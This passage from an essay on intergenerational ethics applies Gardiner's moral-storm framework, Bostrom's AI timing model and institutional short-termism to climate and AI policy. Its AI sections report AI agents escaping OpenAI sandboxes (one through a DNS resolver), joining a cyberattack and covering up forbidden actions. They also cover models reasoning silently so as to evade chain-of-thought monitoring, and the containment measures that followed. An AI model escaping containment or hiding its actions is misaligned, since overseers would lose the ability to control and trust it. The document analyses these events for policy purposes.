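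A vote could help settle the conflict between the old and the young, since both could take part, but it can't settle the one between the living and the unborn, because a majority of the living might approve a gamble that later people would have rejected.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticized the decision to leave future people out. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought people clearly care about what happens after their deaths, since almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if the last generation lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving their present citizens than everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present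 comforts than on climate change or nuclear waste.

Another commenter cited surveys by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This suggests that people care less about future people than Habryka supposes, but even a weak concern can make a large difference. A further commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model assuming the living would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and an improvement of 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from 19 per cent to about 6. The living could therefore make later people much safer and still keep most of what they hoped to gain.

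Bostrom presents his results as the view from one moral standpoint, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also warns that a pause might come too early, drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. In the forum debate he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it might have a place among several moral views. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them. This seems too harsh, since Bostrom states his standpoint in the paper's title and abstract, though people can easily repeat his comparison with surgery without that qualification.

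### Whether haste is an intergenerational storm

A generation that launched advanced AI early for its own benefit would meet several of the conditions for Gardiner's intergenerational storm. It would benefit first, it would care mainly about people already alive, and later people could not punish it. But in the pure intergenerational problem the harm comes late, whereas a failed launch would also kill those who chose it. Early launchers therefore share the risk with later people, and they accept worse odds because they have less time to wait.

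This makes haste harder to condemn than pollution. Centuries of life for billions of people would be a far larger benefit than the modest one in Gardiner's core case, and it is a lot to ask people to die so that others might later be safer. The case against haste is stronger when a small sacrifice would achieve a lot. A generation would treat its successors very badly if it refused to give up a tenth of its life expectancy to cut the risk to everyone after it by two thirds.

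Some failures would resemble Gardiner's storm more closely, such as a slow loss of control that mainly harmed the descendants of the people who launched the AI. Waiting to launch is also what Gardiner calls a back-loaded good, because the generation that waits makes the sacrifice and later generations get most of the benefit. Under his model, each generation will therefore wait too little.

Moral corruption is also a danger, because people who hope to be cured have a motive to believe that the risk is low and the cure is close, and the unborn cannot challenge them. Kulveit expected others to quote Bostrom's paper to support speeding up AI and to forget its assumptions.

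Bostrom also describes the opposite danger, that if the people in charge were always healthy and far from old age, they might put off the launch for decades, and the next group might then find its own reasons to delay. One forum critic thought Bostrom's model would lead to endless delay whoever was in charge, since each new population would want to wait again. This doesn't follow while safety research is working, because the risk keeps falling towards the level at which people with the same death rate would stop waiting. But if younger and healthier people always decided, they would hold out for a lower risk, and the old and sick of each generation would die before the launch.

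## Waiting for better knowledge and better tools

People who put off a costly decision usually say they are waiting for something. A government that keeps its coal plants open may expect clean energy to get cheaper, and a company that trains an AI system it can't fully control may expect researchers to solve the remaining problems later. Waiting is sometimes sensible. For example, a town can put off replacing an old bridge until its engineers finish a survey, provided it keeps lorries off it in the meantime.

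### When waiting is reasonable

Gardiner gives no rule for telling a reasonable delay from an excuse, but his account of how delay makes climate change worse suggests some questions. Anyone who wants to wait should be able to say whether they will learn anything by waiting, whether the problem will grow in the meantime, whether people could undo any damage, and who would bear the harm if the better knowledge or tools never came.

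An invented example shows how the answers interact. Suppose a generation could solve a problem now at a cost of 100. If it waits ten years, there is a probability *p* that someone will find a method costing only 20. Otherwise the solution will cost *F*. The wait itself does 10 of damage. Waiting is cheaper on average if

20*p* + *F*(1 − *p*) + 10 < 100

| Cost if nobody finds a better method (*F*) | Chance of a better method that would justify waiting |
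|---|---|
| 100, because the problem has not grown | More than 12.5% |
| 160, because the problem has grown | More than 50% |
| 1,000, because much of the damage is permanent | More than 93% |
| 10,000, because almost everything is lost | More than 99.3% |

A modest hope justifies waiting when the problem stays the same size, but only near-certainty does when failure would be severe and permanent.

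The chance of a better method also depends on whether anyone looks for one. In the case where *F* is 160, suppose the chance is 30 per cent without research and 70 per cent if the present generation spends 5 on it. Waiting then costs an average of 128 without research, which is worse than acting now, and 77 with it, which is better.

Even then, the wait may be unfair. The present generation pays 5 instead of 100, and its successors pay an average of 72 instead of nothing. To compensate them, the present generation would have to hand over at least 72 of the 95 it has saved. Even with that 72, its successors would still carry the risk, because they would face costs of 170 if the search failed. A selfish generation would hand over nothing and would choose to wait even with no chance of a better method, so a generation's willingness to wait is weak evidence that waiting is wise.

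### Leaving emissions cuts to future technology

Governments that leave most emissions cuts to future technology do badly on all these questions. Clean technology has become much cheaper, but largely because people bought it. Governments subsidised solar panels when they were expensive, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply by making more of them. If every country had waited for prices to fall, solar power would probably still be expensive.

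Waiting also lets the problem grow. Suppose fast cuts would avoid half of the next ten years' emissions, or about 50 billion tonnes of carbon. Without those cuts, the planet would warm by roughly a further 0.08°C. A later generation could try to remove this carbon from the air, which would mean capturing about 183 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even at $100 a tonne, far below the present cost of capturing it from the air by machine, this would cost about $18 trillion. Removal would not bring back lost species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet, and many of the people paying for it would have been born after the decision to wait.

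Deferring cuts is more reasonable in a few industries, such as aviation and cement, where cleaner methods are still scarce or expensive. A government could delay those cuts if it paid for research now and reduced other emissions in the meantime. An essayist in the magazine Asterisk notes that the Biden administration, with near-term climate targets in mind, spent most of its climate subsidies on technologies already on the market, such as wind turbines and electric cars. That may have left too little for research into the harder cases. But anyone who wants to wait should be worried by how slowly the world has moved away from fossil fuels, which the essayist says supplied about 90 per cent of its primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87 per cent.

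### Leaving alignment to later researchers

Delay in AI can mean two opposite things. A company can put off safety work while it builds more capable systems, much as a country burns coal until someone invents a substitute. Or it can put off building those systems until safety work has caught up, and Bostrom tried to calculate the best length for this kind of delay. The questions above apply to both kinds, but only putting off safety work resembles passing the buck.

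One good argument for leaving some of that work until later is that researchers learn more from a real system than from an imagined one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand them fully. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, incidents that nobody could have investigated before they happened.

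Today's models may also be a fairly good starting point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

However, some preparation takes years regardless of what researchers learn later. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2031. If advanced AI is five years away, most of the researchers working on the problem then will be those working on it now, so there will be hardly any later researchers to leave it to.

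The most important situations are also the hardest to study in advance. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system that went rogue could succeed. Researchers can't safely create such a situation to see what the system does, so they have to judge from safer tests. Those tests are a weak basis for confidence at present. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

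How much people would sacrifice by acting now depends on what they do. Stopping AI development until someone solved alignment would mean giving up a great deal, including any medical advances people missed while they waited. Paying more researchers to work on alignment while development continued would require a far smaller sacrifice. Nobody has a complete solution yet, so people have to wait for one either way, but they can look for it now.

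### Leaving alignment to AI systems

AI companies also hope that AI itself will do much of the research. This is central to Carlsmith's picture of how people might solve the alignment problem. The idea is attractive in a way that waiting for better solar panels is not, because the technology that creates the danger would also speed up the search for a remedy.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for it so far. In this study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in a smaller model, including deception, flattery and obedience to users who trick it into ignoring its rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour, and used the scores to guide its next attempt. The best methods greatly reduced the faults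 and also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues gave the same task to 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and did worse than the best of the agents. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not help. The comparison shows that AI can already do some useful alignment work. It doesn't show that the agents are better researchers in general, because eight hours is short for a research project and the agents could try many methods.

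Public tests already existed for these faults, including deception, so researchers could use scores to judge whether a method had worked. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on work that is hard to judge, because people may miss errors. One such task is finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Much of what people would need to know before trusting a very capable system is similarly hard to judge.

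Tests at the research group Epoch AI give a less favourable picture of AI as a researcher. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the best models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82 per cent, but none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

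That last weakness matters most for alignment, because a weak idea does little harm if someone notices it, and a system that prefers its own weak ideas can't be relied on to notice. But a rise of 17 percentage points in a month suggests that some of these weaknesses may not last. Someone who expects them to disappear has a reason to leave work for later AI systems, provided that people can tell when the weaknesses are gone.

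Models are becoming harder to check. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods improve more slowly than models learn to reason silently, people will come to rely more on AI helpers they understand less well.

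Small errors could then accumulate. Suppose each generation of AI systems aligns the next, with an independent 5 per cent chance each time of a serious flaw that later systems inherit. The chance of avoiding any such flaw over ten generations is only about 60 per cent. If people caught and corrected half of the flaws, it would be about 78 per cent. Ten generations of AI could also pass within a few years, so the people who passed on a flaw might bear its effects themselves rather than leave them to their descendants.

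### A pause that OpenAI put to use

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows what a delay can achieve when people use it. In July, thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and announced better security on 18 August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that another agent got out on 20 September. It was supposed to search without access to the live internet, but it reached a public chatbot through the DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

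The escape contradicted OpenAI's safety case, its structured, evidence-based argument that the training was safe enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company halted the affected run and then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further by attacking it. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

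*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape well-protected virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. This work suits AI helpers because people can check whether an attempt succeeded.

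The company can also stop a model faster than before. According to Fortune (2026), the August rules required monitoring tools to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they had to halt the run. By November, a job stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

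This delay does well on the four questions. OpenAI learned something from it, made no progress in training its own most capable models while it lasted, could easily reverse it, and bore much of the burden. The company also bears a 20% compute cost for the safety monitoring it introduced in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

But the pause mostly taught OpenAI how to contain its models, not how to align them. Engineers can find a flaw in containment in eleven days, but they need much longer to learn whether a system would behave well without it. The July pause had also seemed sufficient until an agent escaped a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published during the second pause, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents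 before continuing any training run of this kind. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models improve.

Anthropic had taken a different view in August. The Next Web reports that it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That is reasonable if the safeguards are good, but a company finds out that they have failed only after something has gone wrong. This may be tolerable for a leak of stored web pages, but it would not be for a system able to cause a catastrophe.

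### Complacency about machines

People who hand work to AI systems may gradually stop checking it. In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) argues that several problems combine to make people give up responsibility for decisions that involve AI, which he calls moral complacency. People can't see how the machine reached its answer, they trust machines too readily, and they don't know whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Kaas also thinks AI is capable of reckoning, or skilled calculation, but lacks judgement, which requires an ethical commitment to getting things right. He takes this distinction from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

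Alignment research by AI would combine all of these problems. A system might train its successor, design the safety tests and write a summary for a manager, who approves the release. The manager couldn't follow the training, and after five hundred accurate summaries would have little reason to study the next one closely. If the successor then caused harm, the manager could blame the system, and the company could blame the manager. Even if Kaas is wrong that AI lacks judgement, and its judgement is excellent, nobody would be in charge if people simply accepted its advice.

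Gardiner also lists complacency among the ways moral corruption can work, along with distraction, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. Kaas mostly describes people who stop paying attention, while Gardiner is concerned with people who benefit from looking away. An AI company might both stop paying attention and benefit from it, since checking a machine's work takes effort and costs money.

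### The accusation of selective attention

Gardiner singles out selective attention, in which people dwell on some of a problem's difficulties and neglect the rest. Climate change suits this strategy because it has many parts. A politician can talk sincerely and truthfully about scientific uncertainty and the cost of changing how people live without mentioning the scientific consensus or the interests of future generations. Governments can likewise negotiate a weak agreement and celebrate it as an achievement.

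People on both sides of the AI debate make a similar accusation. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that dramatic talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and from who will share in AI's benefits. They compare it to a Buddhist tale in which a hare hears a fruit fall, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They also see a conflict of interest when technology companies lead the discussion of AI ethics, since those companies profit from AI. An executive who warns about a distant catastrophe can appear responsible while saying little about the people the company's products harm today.

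Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. For example, a US health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is competition, which encourages companies to release systems before testing them properly. Brauner and Chan had helped organise a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They point out that critics who dismissed it as an industry ploy ignored that most of the signatories were academics outside industry.

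The reply works well for measures such as independent audits and public control over computing power, which could reduce both sorts of harm. It doesn't settle how to divide a budget between them, because a team that checks welfare algorithms for bias can't spend the same week testing whether a model will escape from its sandbox. Brauner and Chan accept that the two sorts of harm sometimes require different work.

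Someone worried about extinction could also turn the accusation of selective attention on Jecker and colleagues. They observe that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who therefore never exist are not wronged. That point leaves out the billions of living people whom such a catastrophe would kill. They also cite Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's view that AI was not an imminent catastrophic risk, but that view comes from a 2008 book. Anyone who relied on it now would have a convenient reason to leave extinction to later generations. Still, Jecker and colleagues want people to take extinction seriously alongside other ethical problems, which is close to what Brauner and Chan want.

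People can also distort a debate to encourage action. The essay in Asterisk argues that climate advocates replaced an honest case based on uncertainty with a false certainty. Many scientists treated an extreme emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it assumed that coal use per person would rise sixfold by 2100. Journalists reported that the world had twelve years to prevent catastrophe, but 2030 was roughly the deadline for holding warming to 1.5°C, a target diplomats had chosen. According to the essay, the exaggeration was unnecessary, because people don't need to know exactly how bad warming will be to have a good reason to limit it.

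The advocates wanted to protect future people, but they may still have been prone to moral corruption. The essayist also complains that they came to blame climate change on a few fossil-fuel companies instead of on centuries of industrial growth. That explanation is comfortable for everyone else who enjoys cheap energy, because a driver who blames the companies for everything doesn't have to think about his own emissions. The companies did fund efforts to spread doubt, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt*, and they deserve blame for it.

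### Telling corruption from honest disagreement

A motive is not enough to show that someone is arguing in bad faith. AI companies earn money by continuing development, academics win grants by finding new problems, and old people may live longer if AI develops quickly, but any of them could still be right. How they treat evidence that goes against their interests is a more useful sign of bad faith.

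Honest people apply the same standard to both sides of a question. Someone who ignores extinction because nobody can calculate its probability should be equally doubtful about promises of future cures, which have the same problem. People who expect technology to solve climate change should want to pay for the research. A government that relies on carbon removal in its plans but spends almost nothing on developing it probably doesn't believe its own argument, or doesn't much care whether it is true.

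Honest people can also say in advance what would change their minds. A company that plans to leave alignment to AI systems could name the tests those systems must pass, let outsiders run them, and commit to stopping if the systems fail. Voluntary commitments are easy to abandon, but a published one at least lets other people see when a company has changed its standards. Without one, a company can always say that the next model will be reliable enough.

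OpenAI's conduct in September is mildly encouraging by this standard. When the agent escaped, the company published the assumption that had failed and stopped training, even though it had announced its new security only a month before. But it also had other reasons to act, because its agents had already attacked outside companies and government websites, and another attack would have been very damaging. Outsiders could have learned more about its motives from the decision if the flaw had been visible only to OpenAI and likely to harm people many years later.

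## Short-sighted institutions and the bodies meant to correct them

A government can be honest about a distant danger and still do little about it, because its leaders have to win the next election first. Institutional short-termism is the tendency of governments, companies and voters to neglect effects more than a few years away. It helps explain Gardiner's claim that people care about later generations but live under institutions that barely reflect that concern.

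In *Long Problems* (2024), the political scientist Thomas Hale studies why institutions struggle with problems that span more than a human lifetime. According to a review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he describes three obstacles. The first is the "early action paradox", in which the costs of acting early are known but the benefits are uncertain. The second is that the people who would benefit have no voice yet, so he calls their interests "shadow interests". The third is "institutional lag", in which an institution survives after the problem it was built for has changed. If advanced AI arrives within a decade, its arrival is not a long problem in Hale's sense, though its consequences may be. Institutional lag could be worse for AI than for the climate, because the technology changes much faster.

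### Elections and broken promises

Politicians who have to impose a loss often delay it until after they have left office. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, note that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan both cut public pensions but scheduled the deepest cuts to begin more than a decade later. Postponing a policy's benefits is much less attractive, since a successor will get the credit.

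Elections also make long-term promises hard to believe. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviewed 72 articles and found this problem to be a persistent theme. Economists call it time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looks best now will no longer look best when it is time to carry it out. Suppose a government announces a carbon tax that will start in ten years, and a factory could avoid $15 million of it by spending $10 million on cleaner equipment. If the owner thinks there is an even chance that a later government will cancel the tax, the expected saving is only $7.5 million, which is less than the equipment costs, so the owner doesn't buy it. An AI company deciding how much to spend on meeting a future safety standard can make the same calculation.

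### Voters who reward relief

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides some of the best evidence that voters encourage short-sighted policy. Healy and Malhotra matched federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but on average they showed no response to spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

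Healy and Malhotra estimate that the average dollar spent on disaster preparedness nevertheless prevented about $15 of damage. But the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, and the gap grew.

| Federal spending in the three years before the election (2008 dollars) | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief per person | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| Relief per dollar of damage | $0.11 | $0.59 |
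| Preparedness per person | $1.41 | $0.53 |
| Preparedness per person, including firefighting grants | $1.41 | $3.55 |

Most of those firefighting grants were a response to terrorism.

More than $7 of the $15 came within a single election cycle, and voters still gave no credit for it, so impatience can't be the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. Relief often arrives as a cheque, whereas a flood wall gives everyone a little protection. Television crews film rescues more readily than drainage works. Voters also can't see the damage a flood would have done without the wall.

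Voters may care more about prevention than these results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, because a voter may want flood defences but not know whether the president has paid for any. In that case, politicians could win votes by publicising their preventive work.

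The same difficulty would affect AI even on very short timelines. If a regulator blocked a model that would have caused a disaster, voters would see a delayed product and an angry company, and people would still argue about whether the disaster would have happened.

### Distrust of promised benefits

Jacobs and Matthews tested whether people are less willing to make a sacrifice when its benefits are delayed. In February 2008 they surveyed 1,067 American adults about Social Security, the public pension scheme. Everyone read that the scheme would run short of money and that a modest sacrifice now would avoid larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Some read that the shortage would come in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

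Support for the reform was highest when the shortage was five years away. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 higher than when the shortage was forty years away, a gap roughly as large as the one associated with having a college degree. The real effect of a forty-year delay may be larger, because half of the people told 40 years thought the shortage would come within about 20. Most respondents opposed the reform even when the shortage was near.

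Jacobs and Matthews think distrust explains most of the effect. People who trusted the government to use money well cared little about the delay, while people with low trust cared a great deal. A long wait gives politicians more chances to spend the money on something else. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they report little evidence that people placed a low value on the future or worried about dying before the benefits came.

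The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that timing matters. Researchers could randomly assign dates but not trust, and trusting people may differ from others in other ways. Jacobs and Matthews also told some respondents that experts expected the plan to work, but this raised confidence in its success by only 0.04 on the same kind of scale. Not every later survey has found that trust makes a difference.

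If they are right, however, governments can do something about it. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law put the money in a trust fund reserved for a stated purpose. If a levy on AI companies could be spent only on safety research, it might therefore win more support than a general tax. Distrust can also increase demand for regulation. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the AI bills now before Congress, argues that safety should never depend on "a company's promise".

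### Investors

Companies face pressure from shareholders who can sell at any time. In a survey of about 400 financial executives, published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that 80 per cent would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

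Investors in AI have put enormous sums into data centres that may take years to pay for themselves, so they do not seem especially impatient. A more serious problem is that they can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a $50 million safety programme reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would do $100 billion of damage. The programme is worth $1 billion to society. If the company is worth $4 billion, its shareholders save only $40 million on average, so they would rather take the risk, however soon the accident might happen.

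Making the company liable for all the damage would not change the calculation, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $4 billion. In *Tackling Presentist Bias*, Ojanen argues that technologies such as AI call for action in advance more than liability afterwards, because early choices are hard to reverse. The case for acting in advance is strongest when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

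### People without a vote

Future people cannot vote, donate or protest. Düvel and Schmidt (2026) argue that liberal democracies handle long-term problems badly because lawmakers typically represent those who can vote now. They define a long-term problem as a foreseeable, avoidable harm that will appear only or mainly after about twenty years or more.

A nearer danger excludes fewer of the people it affects from voting, but it still excludes children. More than a fifth of Americans are under eighteen, and a ten-year-old today can't vote for a president until 2036. If advanced AI arrives soon, adults could make the most important decisions about it before that child has any say. Unlike people born in 2100, though, the child has parents who can vote now.

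Düvel and Schmidt think governments have a duty to protect the basic rights of people who can't yet vote, even where this limits what current voters can choose. The duty applies only if the protection is feasible and proportionate and requires sustained, coordinated action. Protection from AI may not meet the last condition if the danger comes soon, since a few decisive measures could matter more than decades of steady policy. Government action would still be about as urgent in that case.

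### When the harm may come within a term or two

The US president elected in 2028 will serve until January 2033, or until 2037 if re-elected. If advanced AI arrives within a decade, as seems quite likely, one of the next few presidents will be in office when it does. A leader who ignores the risk could personally suffer the consequences and be blamed for them, which is rarely true of a leader who ignores sea levels in 2200.

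Recent incidents have already changed American politics. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to hack computer systems. Before then, the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns and concentrated on overriding state AI laws. According to the newsletter The Framework (2026), members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days of learning that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment in July.

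Lawmakers acted promptly, but their response resembles disaster relief more than preparedness. They were reacting to an event that everyone could see, and a law written in response to an escape may do little about a system that behaves well until it is widely used. Hale notes a similar irony in climate change, where people become preoccupied with the immediate crisis as the long-term problem becomes urgent, and lose interest in institutions that look further ahead.

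Every cause of short-termism would still apply to slow harms. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that governments facing one visible crisis after another would keep moving experts and money away from prevention. They would then hand more decisions to AI because people seemed too slow, until too few people had the skills to take the decisions back. In Sahoo's simulation this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. But the shift away from prevention is plausible, because Healy and Malhotra found much the same preference for responding to emergencies over preventing them in ordinary disaster policy.

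### Laws that may arrive too late

Even politicians who want to act quickly have to pass a law and then wait for it to take effect. In early December 2026, three serious bills to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models) were before members of Congress. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

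| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would allow the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require human oversight of AI research. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline also includes civil penalties, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments.

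The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. AI models' time horizons would double five times in that period at the rate METR has measured, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. The regulator would therefore begin work on much more capable systems than those it had prepared for.

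Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which makes the wait longer. If the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, its main measures would start in December 2028, a few weeks before a new president took office and chose a new Commerce Secretary. That president might have little interest in enforcing them.

A long notice period could also encourage the conduct the law is meant to prevent. Climate economists describe a "green paradox", in which fossil-fuel producers respond to the announcement of stricter rules by extracting more before they take effect. Sprinz and Tørstad report that practical limits on extraction often weaken this effect, and a shortage of chips might do the same for AI. Still, a company that expected strict limits in 18 months would have a reason to finish its riskiest training first.

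Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and develop tests, and an unprepared regulator might approve systems it did not understand. Starting the emergency powers first is therefore sensible, but the Secretary would probably have to use them initially with little evidence from the government's own tests. Congress could shorten the gap by paying for staff and tests before the legal duties begin.

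Political attitudes have moved faster than legislation. In June, a draft from the representatives who later introduced the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. In September, two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on another bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Congress tends to propose AI laws without passing them, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

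Governments can act faster without a new law. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approval system into law. Such executive action can begin within weeks, but the next president can end it just as quickly.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. CSIS writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that lawmakers then "scrambled" to make it cover generative models. The act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, over five years after its proposal. The Commission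 published guidelines on the act's transparency rules five days before that date.

Other deadlines have been less firm. Under the original act, most rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, would start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The proposed delay did not cover the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

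A law can leave room for later changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can alter this figure without a new act. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, goes further in a statement published by Capitol Releases, arguing that lawmakers should rely on competing independent verifiers rather than try to write perfect rules and freeze them. Verifiers could update a test much faster than Congress could amend a law. But if companies choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one, so the government would have to check the verifiers too.

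### Gardiner's convention and the UN declaration

In 2014, Gardiner first called for a global constitutional convention for future generations as a remedy for short-termism. He thinks no existing institution has the job of protecting people across generations and that the present generation has a responsibility to create one. Delegates would decide what new institutions the world needs. In his 2022 essay, he defends a remit that extends well beyond the climate, and it could easily include AI.

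No government has called a global constitutional convention, and the process would probably be slow. Negotiators began work on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished in 1982, and it entered into force in 1994. A similar schedule starting in 2027 would end in 2048. The delegates would also belong to the present generation and have the usual reasons to favour themselves. If they made mistakes, a global constitution that was hard to amend might become a mild form of lock-in. A convention could still be worth starting now for slow harms, such as a gradual loss of influence to AI.

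The United Nations took a much smaller step in September 2024, when member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take future people's interests into account and use more long-range planning. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no body that could overrule a government. The General Assembly plans to review it in the session that begins in September 2028. It mentions new technologies in general terms, but member states dealt with AI mainly in a separate agreement adopted the same day.

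Its main use so far may be to give campaigners something to quote. Demos Helsinki's *Towards long-term governance*, for instance, describes how a group of organisations in Finland is using the commitments made at that summit to press for better planning.

### Wales and Finland

Wales has gone further than most places by writing the interests of future generations into law. A 2015 act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to publish its reasons, but the commissioner cannot force it to comply.

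In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister also cited the cost and the damage to wetlands, so it is hard to say how much difference she made. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure, describing the act's duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

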